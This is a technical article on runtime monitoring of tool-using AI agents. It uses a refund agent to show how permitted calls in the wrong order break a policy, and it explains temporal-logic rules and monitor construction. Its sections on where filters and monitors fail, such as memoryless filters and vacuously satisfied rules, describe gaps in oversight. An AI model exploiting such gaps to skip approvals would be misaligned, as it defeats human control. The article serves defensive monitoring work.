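# Detecting Agent Policy Violations That Exist Only in the Order of Permitted Actions

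## How permitted actions can add up to a forbidden sequence

An AI agent is a large language model that acts through *tools*, which are functions that fetch information, such as a customer's record, or change something outside the model, such as a bank balance. A control program runs the agent in a loop. It gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model either returns the next tool call or ends the task. If the model returns a call, the program executes it and adds the result to the history. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from this loop when they describe a policy engine for agents in *Sapien*.

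Organisations that give agents access to customer accounts or payment systems also set policies for them, many of which require actions to happen in a certain order. For example, a supervisor must approve a refund before the money leaves, and a customer must prove their identity before anyone opens the file. An agent can break such a policy by making permitted calls in the wrong order. Methods for finding these violations come largely from two older fields: runtime verification, in which a program checks a running system against a formal rule, and process mining, in which analysts compare recorded runs with a model of how the work should go.

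A *tool call* is one request by the agent to use a tool, with the tool's name and arguments. An *event* is one recorded step of a run, such as a tool call, a result or an approval. The *trace* is the ordered record of all events in one run, and a *prefix* is the part of the trace that has happened so far. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes messages, tool calls and their results in the trace. It leaves out the model's internal reasoning, so a monitor that reads the trace can judge what the agent did but has no access to why.

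Most of the controls that developers ship with agents are *single-action filters*, which judge each pending call on its own. Kekatos and colleagues give typical rules, such as refusing a payment above some amount, limiting the agent to tools that suit the task, and asking the user before any deletion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has permission rules of this kind, which allow a tool, deny it, or make the program ask the user first. Such rules need few resources, are easy to read, and keep an agent from using tools it shouldn't, but they don't control when a permitted tool may run.

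### A refund agent

Suppose a customer-service agent has five tools, `authenticate`, `read_record`, `request_approval`, `refund` and `send_email`. The policy permits all five, with one rule about order: a supervisor must approve the refund before the agent issues it. For simplicity, `request_approval` returns only once the supervisor has agreed, so one event represents both the request and the approval.

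| Step | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `authenticate` | `authenticate` |
| 2 | `read_record` | `read_record` |
| 3 | `request_approval` | `refund` |
| 4 | `refund` | `request_approval` |
| 5 | `send_email` | `send_email` |

Suppose also that the actions have the same arguments in both runs, with the same customer, order and $80 amount. Each run contains one approval, one refund and one email, so an auditor who only counted the actions would find nothing wrong. But in the second run, the supervisor received the approval request after the money had gone, too late for a refusal to stop the refund.

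### Why a filter without history must fail

Let *f* be a filter that takes a call as its only input and returns "allow" or "block". Up to and including the refund, one trace is authenticate, read, approve, refund, and the other is authenticate, read, refund. The last call is the same in both, so *f* returns the same answer for both. It is therefore wrong on one of them, because it either allows the refund that violates the policy or blocks the one that the policy permits.

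Blocking a different call does not solve the problem either, because every call in the violating trace also occurs in the compliant one. A filter that lets the compliant run finish must therefore allow every call in the violating run. Randomizing the decision does not help, because a filter that allows the refund with probability *q* errs with probability *q* on the violating prefix and 1 − *q* on the compliant one, and these error probabilities always add up to 1.

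The argument makes no assumption about how good the filter is at its own task. If one refund in a thousand skips approval, a filter that always allows refunds is right 99.9% of the time on refund calls and misses every violation. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, prove a graded version for filters that return a score instead of a verdict. Write *A* for the pending call, *H* for the history and *p(H, A)* for the probability that the call complies, given both. Under squared error, the best possible scorer that receives only *A* does worse than the best one that receives both by exactly

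E[ Var( *p(H, A)* | *A* ) ],

the average amount by which the compliance probability varies between histories that lead up to the same call. Suppose nine in ten refund calls follow an approval and the tenth does not. The best score for a refund call is then always 0.9, and the mean squared error is 0.09, where a scorer with the full history would have none. A larger model or more training data leaves the 0.09 where it is, because the missing information was never in the input.

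Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, find the same limit in a different case. Their agent is diagnosing a failed software deployment and may select an unreviewed build, record a review, and route production traffic to the selected build. Routing traffic is safe if the agent records a review after selecting the build and unsafe if it skips the review, but the final call is the same in both runs. Their proof reduces this to two actions, *a* and *b*, where either may occur alone but *b* may not follow *a*. Allowing *b* everywhere admits the forbidden pair, and blocking it everywhere rejects a safe run that contains only *b*. A memoryless filter can be safe by blocking everything, but it cannot block every unsafe run and still allow every safe one. The proof also forbids *b* followed by *a*, so the result extends beyond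 rules about order to any rule on which actions may occur together.

### Flags, counters and longer memories

Practitioners will point out that real filters are seldom this simple. They set a flag, `approved = true`, when the supervisor agrees, and allow a refund only if the flag is set. This separates the two traces above. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that some rule engines keep state and that, with enough custom code, such a rule can encode a check over a finite history. But the flag is a record of an earlier event, so a filter that checks it is no longer a function of the call alone, and the proof does not apply to it. The same is true if the refund call must include an approval number, because confirming that the number is genuine requires looking up an earlier event.

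A check must retain enough history to enforce its rule. It has to distinguish two histories whenever some continuation is acceptable after one and forbidden after the other. If no such continuation exists, it can treat them as the same.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks policies for monitoring untrusted programs by how much the monitor must remember. The ranking runs from policies that need no memory to those that need the full sequence of past events. Between them are policies that need only what Fong calls shallow history, which is the *set* of events that have occurred, without their order or how often each occurred. A set of flags records exactly this. It is enough to enforce some well-known policies, such as the Chinese Wall rule, under which a consultant who has opened one company's files may not open a competitor's. It is also enough for the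 refund rule as stated so far.

A monitor that records only the set of past actions cannot enforce every rule. Fong's counterexample is a policy that permits only the sequences *a, b, c, d* and *b, a, d, c*, along with their prefixes. The set is {*a*, *b*} after both *a, b* and *b, a*, so the monitor must allow *c* next to permit the first sequence and *d* next to permit the second. It therefore also allows *a, b, d, c*, which the policy forbids.

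The refund agent has the same problem if the rule says that each approval covers one refund. The sequence approve, refund, approve, refund then complies and approve, refund, refund does not, but the set of past events before the last call is the same in both. The obvious remedy is to lower the flag after every refund. Fong also studies this, calling it forgetting, and shows that it extends what a set of flags can enforce, though no scheme for forgetting covers every policy that a monitor with the full history could enforce. For instance, if the supervisor may grant two approvals in advance, a single flag is not enough and the check needs a counter.

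*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares two rules for a payments assistant that need different amounts of memory. "Send nothing after the user revokes access" depends on one earlier event, so the check needs only one flag. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs a running total for every recipient and every day. Both checks are "stateful", but that term leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know about them, including how much each must store.

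### Order, totals, arguments and text

The transfer cap also shows that a rule can depend on past actions without depending on their order. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in one day, each is within the first limit, but together they come to $270 and exceed the second, whatever their order.

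A rule is generally about order if some rearrangement of the same events would change the verdict. Otherwise, it is about totals or which events occurred. The refund rule depends on order, since swapping steps 3 and 4 turns one trace into the other. The spending limit does not, although a monitor still has to read the purchases one by one to stop the third.

Other violations can be detected without looking at earlier actions. A refund call with a negative amount is wrong regardless of what came before it, so a single-action filter is the right tool for catching it. An email that abuses the customer or gives away someone's medical details is wrong because of what the text means. Detecting that requires a classifier or a reader, and Kekatos and colleagues place such judgements outside structural monitoring.

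In practice the boundaries are less tidy. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, sort the calls that their policy checker stopped on a customer-service benchmark into five categories:

- malformed calls, for example to an unknown tool;
- calls that the current state rules out, such as cancelling a flight that has departed;
- calls that lack a required earlier event, such as cancelling a flight before looking up its details;
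- calls without authority;
- calls that the policy prohibits whatever else has happened.

The third category, called temporal incompatibility, covers 411 of the 1,702 stopped calls, mostly cases of acting before authenticating the customer or reading the record. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy account for 164 of the 411. But the scheme puts a missing customer confirmation in the authority category, although a confirmation is also an event that should have come first. The unapproved refund in the running example would probably belong there too. The share of order violations therefore depends a good deal on how one separates the two categories.

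Written policies depend heavily on what happened before the call. Kang and colleagues split the airline policy of the same benchmark into 43 requirements. They found that checking 29 of them requires the dialogue or the result of an earlier look-up, while the other 14 can be checked from the call's arguments alone. Not all of the 29 are about order. Some depend on what the customer said, such as the reason for a cancellation, and a trace that records only tool names would not be enough to check those either.

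One violation can also combine several kinds. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that plans medical evacuations. It obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list, and sends the aircraft over. Each call is permitted on its own, but the free text of the amended list mentions ammunition, and a marked aircraft may not carry anything outside its medical function. To refuse the last call, a monitor must take into account the earlier grant of the marking, where the aircraft is going, and what the text means.

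### Four ways for compliant steps to break a policy

Kurady and colleagues use the term *compositional policy violation* for the wider family of runs in which every step works correctly and passes its own check, but the run as a whole breaks the policy that governs it. No component has a bug, and no attacker is needed. The paper describes four types, with most examples taken from commercial insurance, where a chain of software agents prepares an application for a quote. All the cases are constructed, the paper contains no experiment, and its proposed detector is only a design. The taxonomy therefore shows how such violations can arise, but not how often they do.

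Three of the types do not depend on order under the shuffling test. The first is the Cumulative Sum Violation, as in the example of the three $90 purchases.

In Authority Creep, several steps each make a defensible judgement that lowers the count used to decide who handles a case. An application has four irregularities, and the policy sends any application with three or more to a human. One component resolves an address mismatch, another removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third judges a floor-area discrepancy immaterial. The routing step receives a count of one and does not escalate the application. Any one of these removals alone would have left three irregularities, which is still enough for escalation. With two such steps, whichever runs second takes the count below three, so reversing them changes which component appears responsible but not the outcome.

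Context Collapse concerns information lost before it reaches the person who decides. Each agent in the chain summarises the file faithfully for the next, but each summary drops a little. Intake records five facts that matter. The underwriter's packet contains only one of them and supports acceptance, whereas the full submission supported referral. One of the lost details is a note that a $180K loss was "under investigation", which was dropped one summary before the amount was. Each summary builds on the one before, but a monitor that checked the order of events would find it correct, because the review took place before the insurer committed itself.

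That leaves Threshold Laundering, which does depend on order. The policy requires an account with more than $250K of losses over the past five years to go to an underwriting manager before anyone quotes a price. The first document shows losses of $210K. A *gate*, a step that tests a condition and routes the case accordingly, finds the total under the limit and sends the account down the automatic path. Then a second document arrives with a further claim of $75K, which is closed, correctly dated and within the five years. The intake step records it properly. Losses now total $285K, but the system still quotes automatically because nothing checks the total against the limit again.

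The gate applied the rule before the final figure arrived, and the intake step that received the figure didn't have the rule. If the second document had arrived before the gate ran, the gate would have produced a referral. The refund agent could fail in the same way if a supervisor approved $80 and the agent then found a second item on the order and refunded $120 on the strength of the earlier approval.

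Kurady and colleagues argue that the repair depends on where the guarded quantity changes. If it changes after the gate, as in the referral case, the check has to move later or run again on the figure that the system is about to commit. If a total builds up across steps with no gate of its own, one has to be added to check the total. If the change happens upstream, the gate is already in the right place but needs more information. In Authority Creep it must trace the count back through the steps that reduced it, and in Context Collapse it must go back to the original submission. The scheme is useful because it rules out some popular fixes, such as moving the underwriter's review later or using a more careful underwriter, neither of which would help with Context Collapse.

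They grant that running every gate last works for one quantity, but argue that it does not generalise. To test the final figure, the late gate needs the running total from earlier steps and a rule that belonged to another step, so it is now checking the whole run. That seems right, and it means that anyone who proposes the late gate has accepted that local checks are not enough.

Their other reason is that a workflow may guard several quantities that settle at different times (losses after intake, premium after rating, exposure after later amendments), so no single check can come late enough for all of them. This reason is weaker as it stands, because a check immediately before the insurer commits would come after all three. It is stronger when a run commits itself more than once, as it usually does when an agent chooses its own next call. Such an agent may issue a refund, read another record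 and issue a second refund, and a check at the end of the run would come after both refunds had been paid. For the refund agent, the check belongs before each refund and should use the history up to that point.

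## Writing rules about order in temporal logic

Two programmers could implement the rule that a supervisor must approve a refund before the agent issues it in different ways. One might let a single approval cover every refund in the run, while the other requires a new approval each time. A monitor needs a rule with only one reading. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for writing such rules about order in time. The version usually used for checking programs is *linear temporal logic*, or LTL.

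*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) adapted temporal logic from tense logic, which logicians had developed to study statements about the past and the future. Earlier definitions of a correct program mostly described the result it should return when it finished. That did not suit an operating system, which is supposed to keep running and respond to each request. Pnueli used two operators, G for "always from now on" and F for "eventually", and combined them in formulas such as `G(p → F q)`. If *p* is a request and *q* is the system granting it, the formula means that the system eventually grants every request.

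### The operators

An LTL formula is true or false at a given position in a trace. The simplest formulas are event names, so `refund` is true at a position if the event there is a refund. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and `p → q` is true wherever `p` is false. The temporal operators refer to other positions.

| Operator | True at a position if |
|---|---|
| `G p` (always) | *p* is true there and at every later position |
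| `F p` (eventually) | *p* is true there or at some later position |
| `X p` (next) | there is a next position and *p* is true at it |
| `p U q` (until) | *q* is true there or later, and *p* is true at every position before that |
| `p W q` (weak until) | `p U q` is true, or *p* is true from there to the end |
| `O p` (once) | *p* is true there or at some earlier position |
| `p S q` (since) | *q* is true there or earlier, and *p* is true at every position after that, up to the current one |
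| `Y p` (previous) | there is a previous position and *p* is true at it |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. Rules that look back therefore usually start with G, which requires the rest of the formula to be true at every position.

The approval rule is `¬refund W approval`, where `approval` stands for the `request_approval` event. In the violating trace of the running example, the agent authenticates the customer and then reads the record, so the first two positions contain no refund. The refund comes third, before any approval, so the formula is false, and the approval at the fourth position cannot make it true.

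If the rule used U instead of W, it would also require an approval to occur at some point. Every run in which a customer only asks a question and gets an answer, with no refund, would then count as a violation.

F includes the present, so the correct formula for "at most one refund per run" is `G(refund → ¬X F refund)`, where X moves the check to the next position. Without X, the formula `G(refund → ¬F refund)` forbids all refunds, because `F refund` is already true at each refund.

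### What changes when the run ends

In standard LTL a trace never ends, which suited the operating systems Pnueli reasoned about. An agent's run, however, ends when the model makes no further call or the control program stops it. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines LTLf, the version of LTL for traces that end. LTLf has the same operators as LTL, but they range only over the positions up to the end of the trace.

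Whether traces end matters most for duties. Suppose the agent can freeze an account while it looks into a complaint, and must unfreeze it afterwards: `G(freeze → F unfreeze)`. If traces never ended, no finite record could violate this rule, because the agent might still unfreeze the account later. In LTLf, where traces are finite, a trace that ends with the account frozen violates the rule. The verdict therefore depends on where the system ends each trace. If the customer returns the next day and the system starts a new trace, the old trace still violates the rule even if the agent unfreezes the account in the new one.

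Some formulas lose their usual meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, `G F save` means that the agent saves its work infinitely often. On a finite trace, it means only that the last event is a save. No event follows the last one, so `F save` holds there only if that event is a save, and in that case `F save` also holds at every earlier position. De Giacomo and Vardi show that `F G save` reduces to the same condition, while a conditional duty such as the one about freezing keeps a useful meaning.

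The X in the table is strong next, which is always false at the last position of a run. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) also defines weak next, which is always true there. If a rule requires the agent to email the customer immediately after a refund, and the run ends with the refund, the run violates the rule written with strong next but not the one written with weak next.

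A strong next can also make a rule impossible to satisfy once its trigger occurs. For example, `G(check → X(wait ∧ X check))` requires each status check to be followed by a wait and then another check. No finite trace that contains a check can satisfy it, because every check requires another one two positions later. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked students and researchers to describe a similar formula, and seven answers missed this problem. If both next operators are weak, the run can end without violating the rule.

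### Common rule shapes

People who write many such rules seldom build each one from the operators. DECLARE, a language for describing business processes that Maja Pesic and Wil van der Aalst developed from 2006, has templates such as *precedence* and *response*, and the analyst only fills in the activities. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) gives the formulas behind the main templates, and *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (Bergami, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2021) explains them in plain sentences. The table below applies six of the templates to the refund agent, which now also has the tools `freeze`, `unfreeze` and `replace` (which sends the customer a new item).

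| Rule | Formula | DECLARE template | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required checkpoint: no refund before an approval | `¬refund W approval` | precedence | authenticate, approval, refund | authenticate, refund, approval |
| Forbidden sequence: no email after reading a record | `G(read_record → ¬F send_email)` | not succession | authenticate, send_email, read_record | authenticate, read_record, send_email |
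| Duty to follow up: unfreeze every frozen account | `G(freeze → F unfreeze)` | response | freeze, read_record, unfreeze | freeze, unfreeze, freeze |
| One approval per refund | `G(refund → Y(¬refund S approval))` | alternate precedence | approval, refund, approval, refund | approval, refund, refund |
| Mutual exclusion: a refund or a replacement, never both | `¬(F refund ∧ F replace)` | not co-existence | approval, refund | replace, approval, refund |
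| Immediate succession: an email directly after each refund | `G(refund → X send_email)` | chain response | approval, refund, send_email | approval, refund, read_record, send_email |

The forbidden sequence comes from a stricter policy than the one in the running example, where even the compliant agent reads a record and later sends an email. An organisation might adopt the stricter policy to keep customer data out of emails.

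Checking a mutual exclusion rule requires the agent's action history, even though the rule is not about order. For example, whether a refund is acceptable depends on whether the agent has already sent a replacement.

Which event comes immediately after another depends on what the trace records. If the system logs the result of each call as a separate event, the event after the refund call is its result, so every run with a refund violates the rule. The rule's author then has to apply it to a trace that contains only calls, or mention the result in the formula.

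A DECLARE model is a set of such constraints, and it permits every run that breaks none of them, whereas a flowchart forbids whatever it leaves out. The open approach suits an agent that chooses its own next call, because nobody can list all its acceptable runs in advance. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate it with a ticket office. The customer may pay at most once, must get a ticket after paying and cannot get one before, must accept the terms either before or after paying, and cannot both collect the ticket and cancel. Beyond these four constraints, the customer may do anything in any order. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies the same approach to language-model agents, with rules such as `G(search → F cite)`, which requires the agent to follow every search with a citation.

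LTLf cannot express every pattern that a simple program can check. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of a trace with an even number of events. LTLf also cannot express a policy that sends every second refund to an auditor, however many refunds there are, because the monitor has to track whether the count is odd or even. De Giacomo and Vardi propose an extension that adds regular expressions to the logic. It covers such patterns and has the same worst-case complexity as LTLf for the main reasoning tasks.

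### Looking back from the pending call

The approval rule can also use the past operator `O`. The formula `G(refund → O approval)` means "at every refund, there has already been an approval". The same traces satisfy this formula and `¬refund W approval`. The past form suits a gate, which must allow or block a call before it runs and has only the history so far. When a refund is pending, the gate adds it to the history and checks whether `O approval` is true.

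The contrast is clearer for the forbidden sequence. The formula `G(read_record → ¬F send_email)` applies when the agent reads a record, but compliance depends on whether the agent sends an email later. The gate has to allow the read and store the restriction. The equivalent formula `G(send_email → ¬O read_record)` applies when the agent tries to send an email, so the gate can check whether the agent has already read a record and still block the call.

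Burattin and colleagues list these two formulas as separate templates, *not response* and *not precedence*. They differ in their *activation*, the event that triggers the rule, and this affects how many violations a report shows. If the agent reads two records and then sends one email, the forward-looking rule has two violating activations and the backward-looking rule has one. If it reads one record and then sends two emails, the counts are reversed. A run that violates one rule always violates the other, but an auditor who compares violation counts between systems needs to know which formula each system uses.

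Turning past-time rules into monitors can also take less computation. According to *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020), a logic with only past operators can express exactly what LTLf can, and its formulas allow an exponential improvement in computing the state machine that checks them. Converting an existing formula from one form to the other takes a lot of computation, however, so an author who wants this benefit should write the rule in past form from the start. Pnueli left out the past operators because the future ones were adequate for his proofs, but those proofs covered all possible executions of a known program, whereas a gate checks a single unfinished run.

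Some rules cannot be enforced at individual calls, even when they are written in terms of the past. For example, if an agent must unfreeze an account after freezing it, the freeze is allowed and no later call violates the rule. Elkoussy and Perez's system checks such duties after the run ends, and checks the other rules before each call. The duty to unfreeze can still be written in terms of the past, as a condition on the last position in the run: `¬O freeze ∨ (¬freeze S unfreeze)`. This means that the agent has either never frozen an account or not frozen one since it last unfroze one. A control program could test this condition when the agent asks to end the run.

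### Rules that pass too easily

The formula `G(refund → O approval)` accepts any earlier approval, so an agent can obtain one approval and then issue five refunds without violating it. The formula `G(refund → Y(¬refund S approval))` requires a new approval for each refund. It checks, at the position just before each refund, that an approval has occurred with no refund since. Without the Y, the check would include the current refund, which would make `¬refund` false and rule out every refund.

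An approval can also be out of date because the order changed after the supervisor gave it, as when the agent refunds $120 on an $80 approval. If the trace records the change as an event, `amend`, the rule can require a new approval after it:

`G(refund → Y((¬refund ∧ ¬amend) S approval))`

The formula still accepts an approval for a different customer because it refers only to the kinds of event. Matching the customer and the amount requires rules that compare values.

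Ready-made predicates can have the same weakness. In AgentLTL, `Before(a, b)` compares only the first occurrence of each tool, so it is true of a run with one approval followed by two refunds. It is also false if either tool never occurs, so on its own it would reject a run without a refund. `Called(t)` is true at every position if the tool occurs anywhere in the trace. If the rule that a citation must follow every search were written with this predicate, it would accept a run in which the agent cites first and searches afterwards. Elkoussy and Perez provide other predicates that compare particular occurrences, but whoever writes a rule has to know which one to use.

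A rule can also hold because its trigger never occurs, which Burattin and colleagues call *vacuous satisfaction*. This is often harmless, since a run without a refund complies with the refund rule. But if the tool is named `issue_refund` in the log and `refund` in the rule, every run satisfies the rule, including those that skip the approval.

Counting activations exposes the problem. Burattin and colleagues describe a violation ratio, the share of activations that break the rule, and a fulfilment ratio, the share that satisfy it. Both are zero if there are no activations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs each contain one refund, and one of those refunds skips approval. Then 99.9% of runs comply, but the violation ratio is 10%. The violation ratio is more useful for judging how the agent handles refunds.

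Vacuous satisfaction can also hide a conflict between rules. One rule in the table forbids emails after the agent reads a record, and another requires an email directly after each refund. Suppose a third rule requires the agent to read the record before any refund. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they forbid all refunds, because the required email would always come after the read. Test runs without refunds would not reveal the conflict, because they satisfy both refund rules vacuously.

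An author can find such conflicts by using a solver to check whether any trace that contains a refund satisfies all the rules. De Giacomo and Vardi report that this problem is PSPACE-complete for LTLf, so no known method is fast on every set of rules. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that the problem becomes NP-complete if traces have a bounded length. That is still hard in the worst case, but the bound is natural for agents with a limit on the number of calls.

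Experts make mistakes in these formulas too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk whose introduction to LTL contained an error neither the speaker nor the audience spotted. They surveyed students and researchers over two years and found that errors were most common in translating English into formulas, which anyone writing agent rules has to do.

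In the later study of finite traces, Greenman and colleagues found errors in 21% and 25% of the formulas that two classes of students wrote, and in 34% of those from researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logic. The researchers had less time and answered a random subset of the questions, so the figures do not show that they were worse than the students. All three groups made far fewer errors (2% to 8%) when judging whether a given trace satisfies a given formula, which is a good reason to test every new rule on a few short traces.

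For one of the study's prompts, participants had to write a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once. Fourteen people gave an answer that, for refunds, would be `F(refund ∧ X G ¬refund)`. This requires a refund with no refund after it, which is also true of the last of several refunds, so the trace "approval, refund, refund, send_email" satisfies the formula. The trace "approval, refund" contains exactly one refund but does not satisfy it, because X requires another event after the refund. A correct version is `F refund ∧ G(refund → ¬X F refund)`.

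## Turning a rule into a monitor

A monitor usually checks a temporal formula by keeping a summary of the history and updating it with each new event. Re-reading the whole trace after every event would also work, but each check would take longer than the last. For any LTL formula that refers only to kinds of event, a finite number of possible summaries is enough, and the monitor is a *finite-state machine*. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, uses a type called a Moore machine. It has a finite set of states with one starting state, a table that gives the next state for every state and event, and a verdict for each state. The same machine can follow a live run or process a stored log.

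### Building a machine by hand

Take the rule that each refund needs its own approval, `G(refund → Y(¬refund S approval))`. To judge whatever comes next, a monitor needs to know whether an approval has occurred since the last refund, and whether the agent has already broken the rule. This gives three states:

| Current state | After `approval` | After `refund` | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
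| No approval held | Approval held | Violated | No approval held |
| Approval held | Approval held | No approval held | Approval held |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The machine starts in "no approval held". On the trace "approval, refund, refund", it moves to "approval held" after the approval, back to "no approval held" after the first refund, and to "violated" after the second.

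The table also shows that approvals do not add up under the formula. A second approval leaves the machine in "approval held", so the trace "approval, approval, refund, refund" is a violation. Allowing two approvals in advance would take a fourth state. If there is no limit on advance approvals, no finite machine is enough, because the monitor would have to distinguish every possible number of unused approvals.

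The smallest machine that can monitor a rule has one state for each group of histories that must be distinguished from the others. Here, a refund violates the rule when no approval is held but not when one is, and histories that already contain a violation form a third group, so the monitor needs at least three states.

### The general construction

For larger rules, it is safer to generate the machine from the formula. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give a procedure that works for any LTL formula and produces the smallest deterministic machine. They use standard LTL, so they treat the trace so far as the beginning of an infinite one. The procedure has six steps:

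1. Write down the rule and its negation.
2. Translate each into a *Büchi automaton*, a machine that accepts or rejects infinite traces. It may have several possible next states for one event, and it accepts a trace if some path through it visits an accepting state infinitely often.
3. For every state, check whether the automaton accepts at least one infinite trace that starts there.
4. Mark the states that pass this check as accepting, and use the automata on finite prefixes. The automaton for the rule now accepts a prefix if some continuation satisfies the rule, and the automaton for the negation accepts it if some continuation violates the rule.
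5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each event leads to exactly one next state. The new states are sets of old ones.
6. Combine the two into one machine that runs them side by side, give each state a verdict, and merge the states that no continuation can tell apart.

For the simpler rule `¬refund W approval`, both automata stay in their starting states while the agent authenticates the customer and reads the record. Some continuations still satisfy the rule and others violate it, so the verdict is open. If a refund comes next, the automaton for the rule has no move, so no continuation can satisfy the rule and the verdict is "false". If an approval comes first, the automaton for the negation has no move, and the verdict is "true". The finished machine has three states, one for each verdict.

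Bauer and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a rule of nearly the same form, which forbids a C++ program from starting a thread until it has finished initialising. Their combined machine has four states before the last step merges two of them.

### Rewriting the formula after each event

*Formula progression* works without a machine built in advance. After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with a new one that the rest of the trace must satisfy. It replaces each event name with "true" or "false", depending on whether that event has just occurred, and rewrites `X p` as `p`. If *p* and *q* are rewritten as *p′* and *q′*, then `G p` becomes `p′ ∧ G p`, and `p W q` becomes `q′ ∨ (p′ ∧ (p W q))`.

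These steps work on future operators, so the rule about one approval per refund must be written with them. Let *A* stand for `¬refund W approval` and *R* for `G(refund → X A)`. The rule is then `A ∧ R`, which forbids a refund before the first approval and, after each refund, forbids another until a new approval.

| Event | Formula for the rest of the trace | Matching state |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `A ∧ R` | No approval held |
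| `approval` | `R` | Approval held |
| `refund` | `A ∧ R` | No approval held |
| `refund` | false | Violated |

The approval makes *A* true, so only *R* remains. The first refund triggers the condition inside *R*, which adds *A* back. The second refund makes *A* false, which makes the whole formula false. The three formulas match the three states of the hand-built machine, but the monitor computes each one only when the run reaches it.

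The table shows the formulas after simplification. For example, an authentication at the start turns *A* into `false ∨ (true ∧ A)`, which simplifies back to *A*. Without simplification, the formula can grow exponentially. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) reports that developers who use progression for testing and monitoring have kept formulas manageable in most practical cases by simplifying them after every event, although some formulas still grow exponentially.

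Simplification also affects how soon the monitor reaches a verdict. On an infinite trace, `X refund ∨ X ¬refund` is true whatever happens, but a monitor whose simplifier applies only the basic rules for "and" and "or" reports this one event late. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives every verdict at the earliest possible event if the simplifier recognises all formulas that are always true or always false. They checked the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. Such a simplifier can be slow because the simple way to build one is to translate the formula and its negation into Büchi automata. A practical monitor may therefore have to give some verdicts late.

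### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A partial trace is a *bad prefix* if every way of continuing it breaks the rule, and a *good prefix* if every way of continuing it satisfies the rule. The three-valued logic LTL3, which Bauer and colleagues introduced, gives the verdict "false" for bad prefixes, "true" for good ones and "undecided" for the rest. They argue that two values would mislead, because a monitor would have to report an undecided case as either a success or a failure.

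The verdicts "true" and "false" are permanent in LTL3, so the monitor can stop as soon as it reaches either one. Under `¬refund W approval`, for example, the first approval makes the verdict "true". The rule that requires a new approval for each refund never becomes "true", because two more refunds in a row would always break it. For that rule, "undecided" means only that no violation has occurred so far.

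LTL3 produces the same three-state machine for `¬refund W approval` and `¬refund U approval` because its verdicts don't indicate whether the run would comply if it stopped now. Before any approval or refund, both formulas are undecided, but a run that ended there would satisfy the one with W and violate the one with U.

De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts for business processes, whose traces are finite: satisfied for now, violated for now, satisfied for good and violated for good. They build one automaton for the LTLf formula and label its states. A state is accepting if a run that stopped there would comply. The verdict is "for now" if the automaton can still reach a state of the other kind, and "for good" if it cannot. The verdict that holds when the run ends becomes final.

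The table below shows these verdicts for a run in which the agent freezes an account, issues a refund without approval, and never unfreezes the account.

| Event | Approval before any refund: `¬refund W approval` | Unfreeze after freezing: `G(freeze → F unfreeze)` |
|---|---|---|
| `authenticate` | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| `freeze` | Satisfied for now | Violated for now |
| `refund` | Violated for good | Violated for now |
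| `send_email` | Violated for good | Violated for now |
| (run ends) | Violated for good | Violated for good |

The missed checkpoint becomes a definite violation as soon as the refund is made, because a later approval cannot repair it. The missing follow-up becomes definite only when the run ends, because the agent could have unfrozen the account at any step before that. The control program therefore has to send the monitor a signal when the run is over. If the program crashes before sending it, the duty stays "violated for now" in the monitor's records.

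A verdict of "violated for now" should not raise an alarm by itself, because every compliant run that freezes an account receives it until the agent unfreezes the account. The verdict is more useful for listing the duties the agent has yet to complete.

A monitor for several rules together can detect a violation before the monitors for the individual rules do. In the ticket office example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer could pay, accept the terms and then cancel. At that point, the duty to provide a ticket is only violated for now, and the ban on having both a ticket and a cancellation is satisfied for now. But no continuation can satisfy both rules, so a monitor for their conjunction reports "violated for good" at the cancellation.

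### Safety, co-safety and monitorability

A rule is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Required checkpoints, forbidden sequences, mutual exclusions and requirements to complete tasks in a given order are all safety properties. The last example comes from *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019), which concerns the control of physical systems.

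A rule is a *co-safety property* if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. An example is `F approval`, which becomes "true" at the first approval. The formula `¬refund U approval` is also a co-safety property but not a safety property, because an agent that read records forever would violate it without producing a bad prefix.

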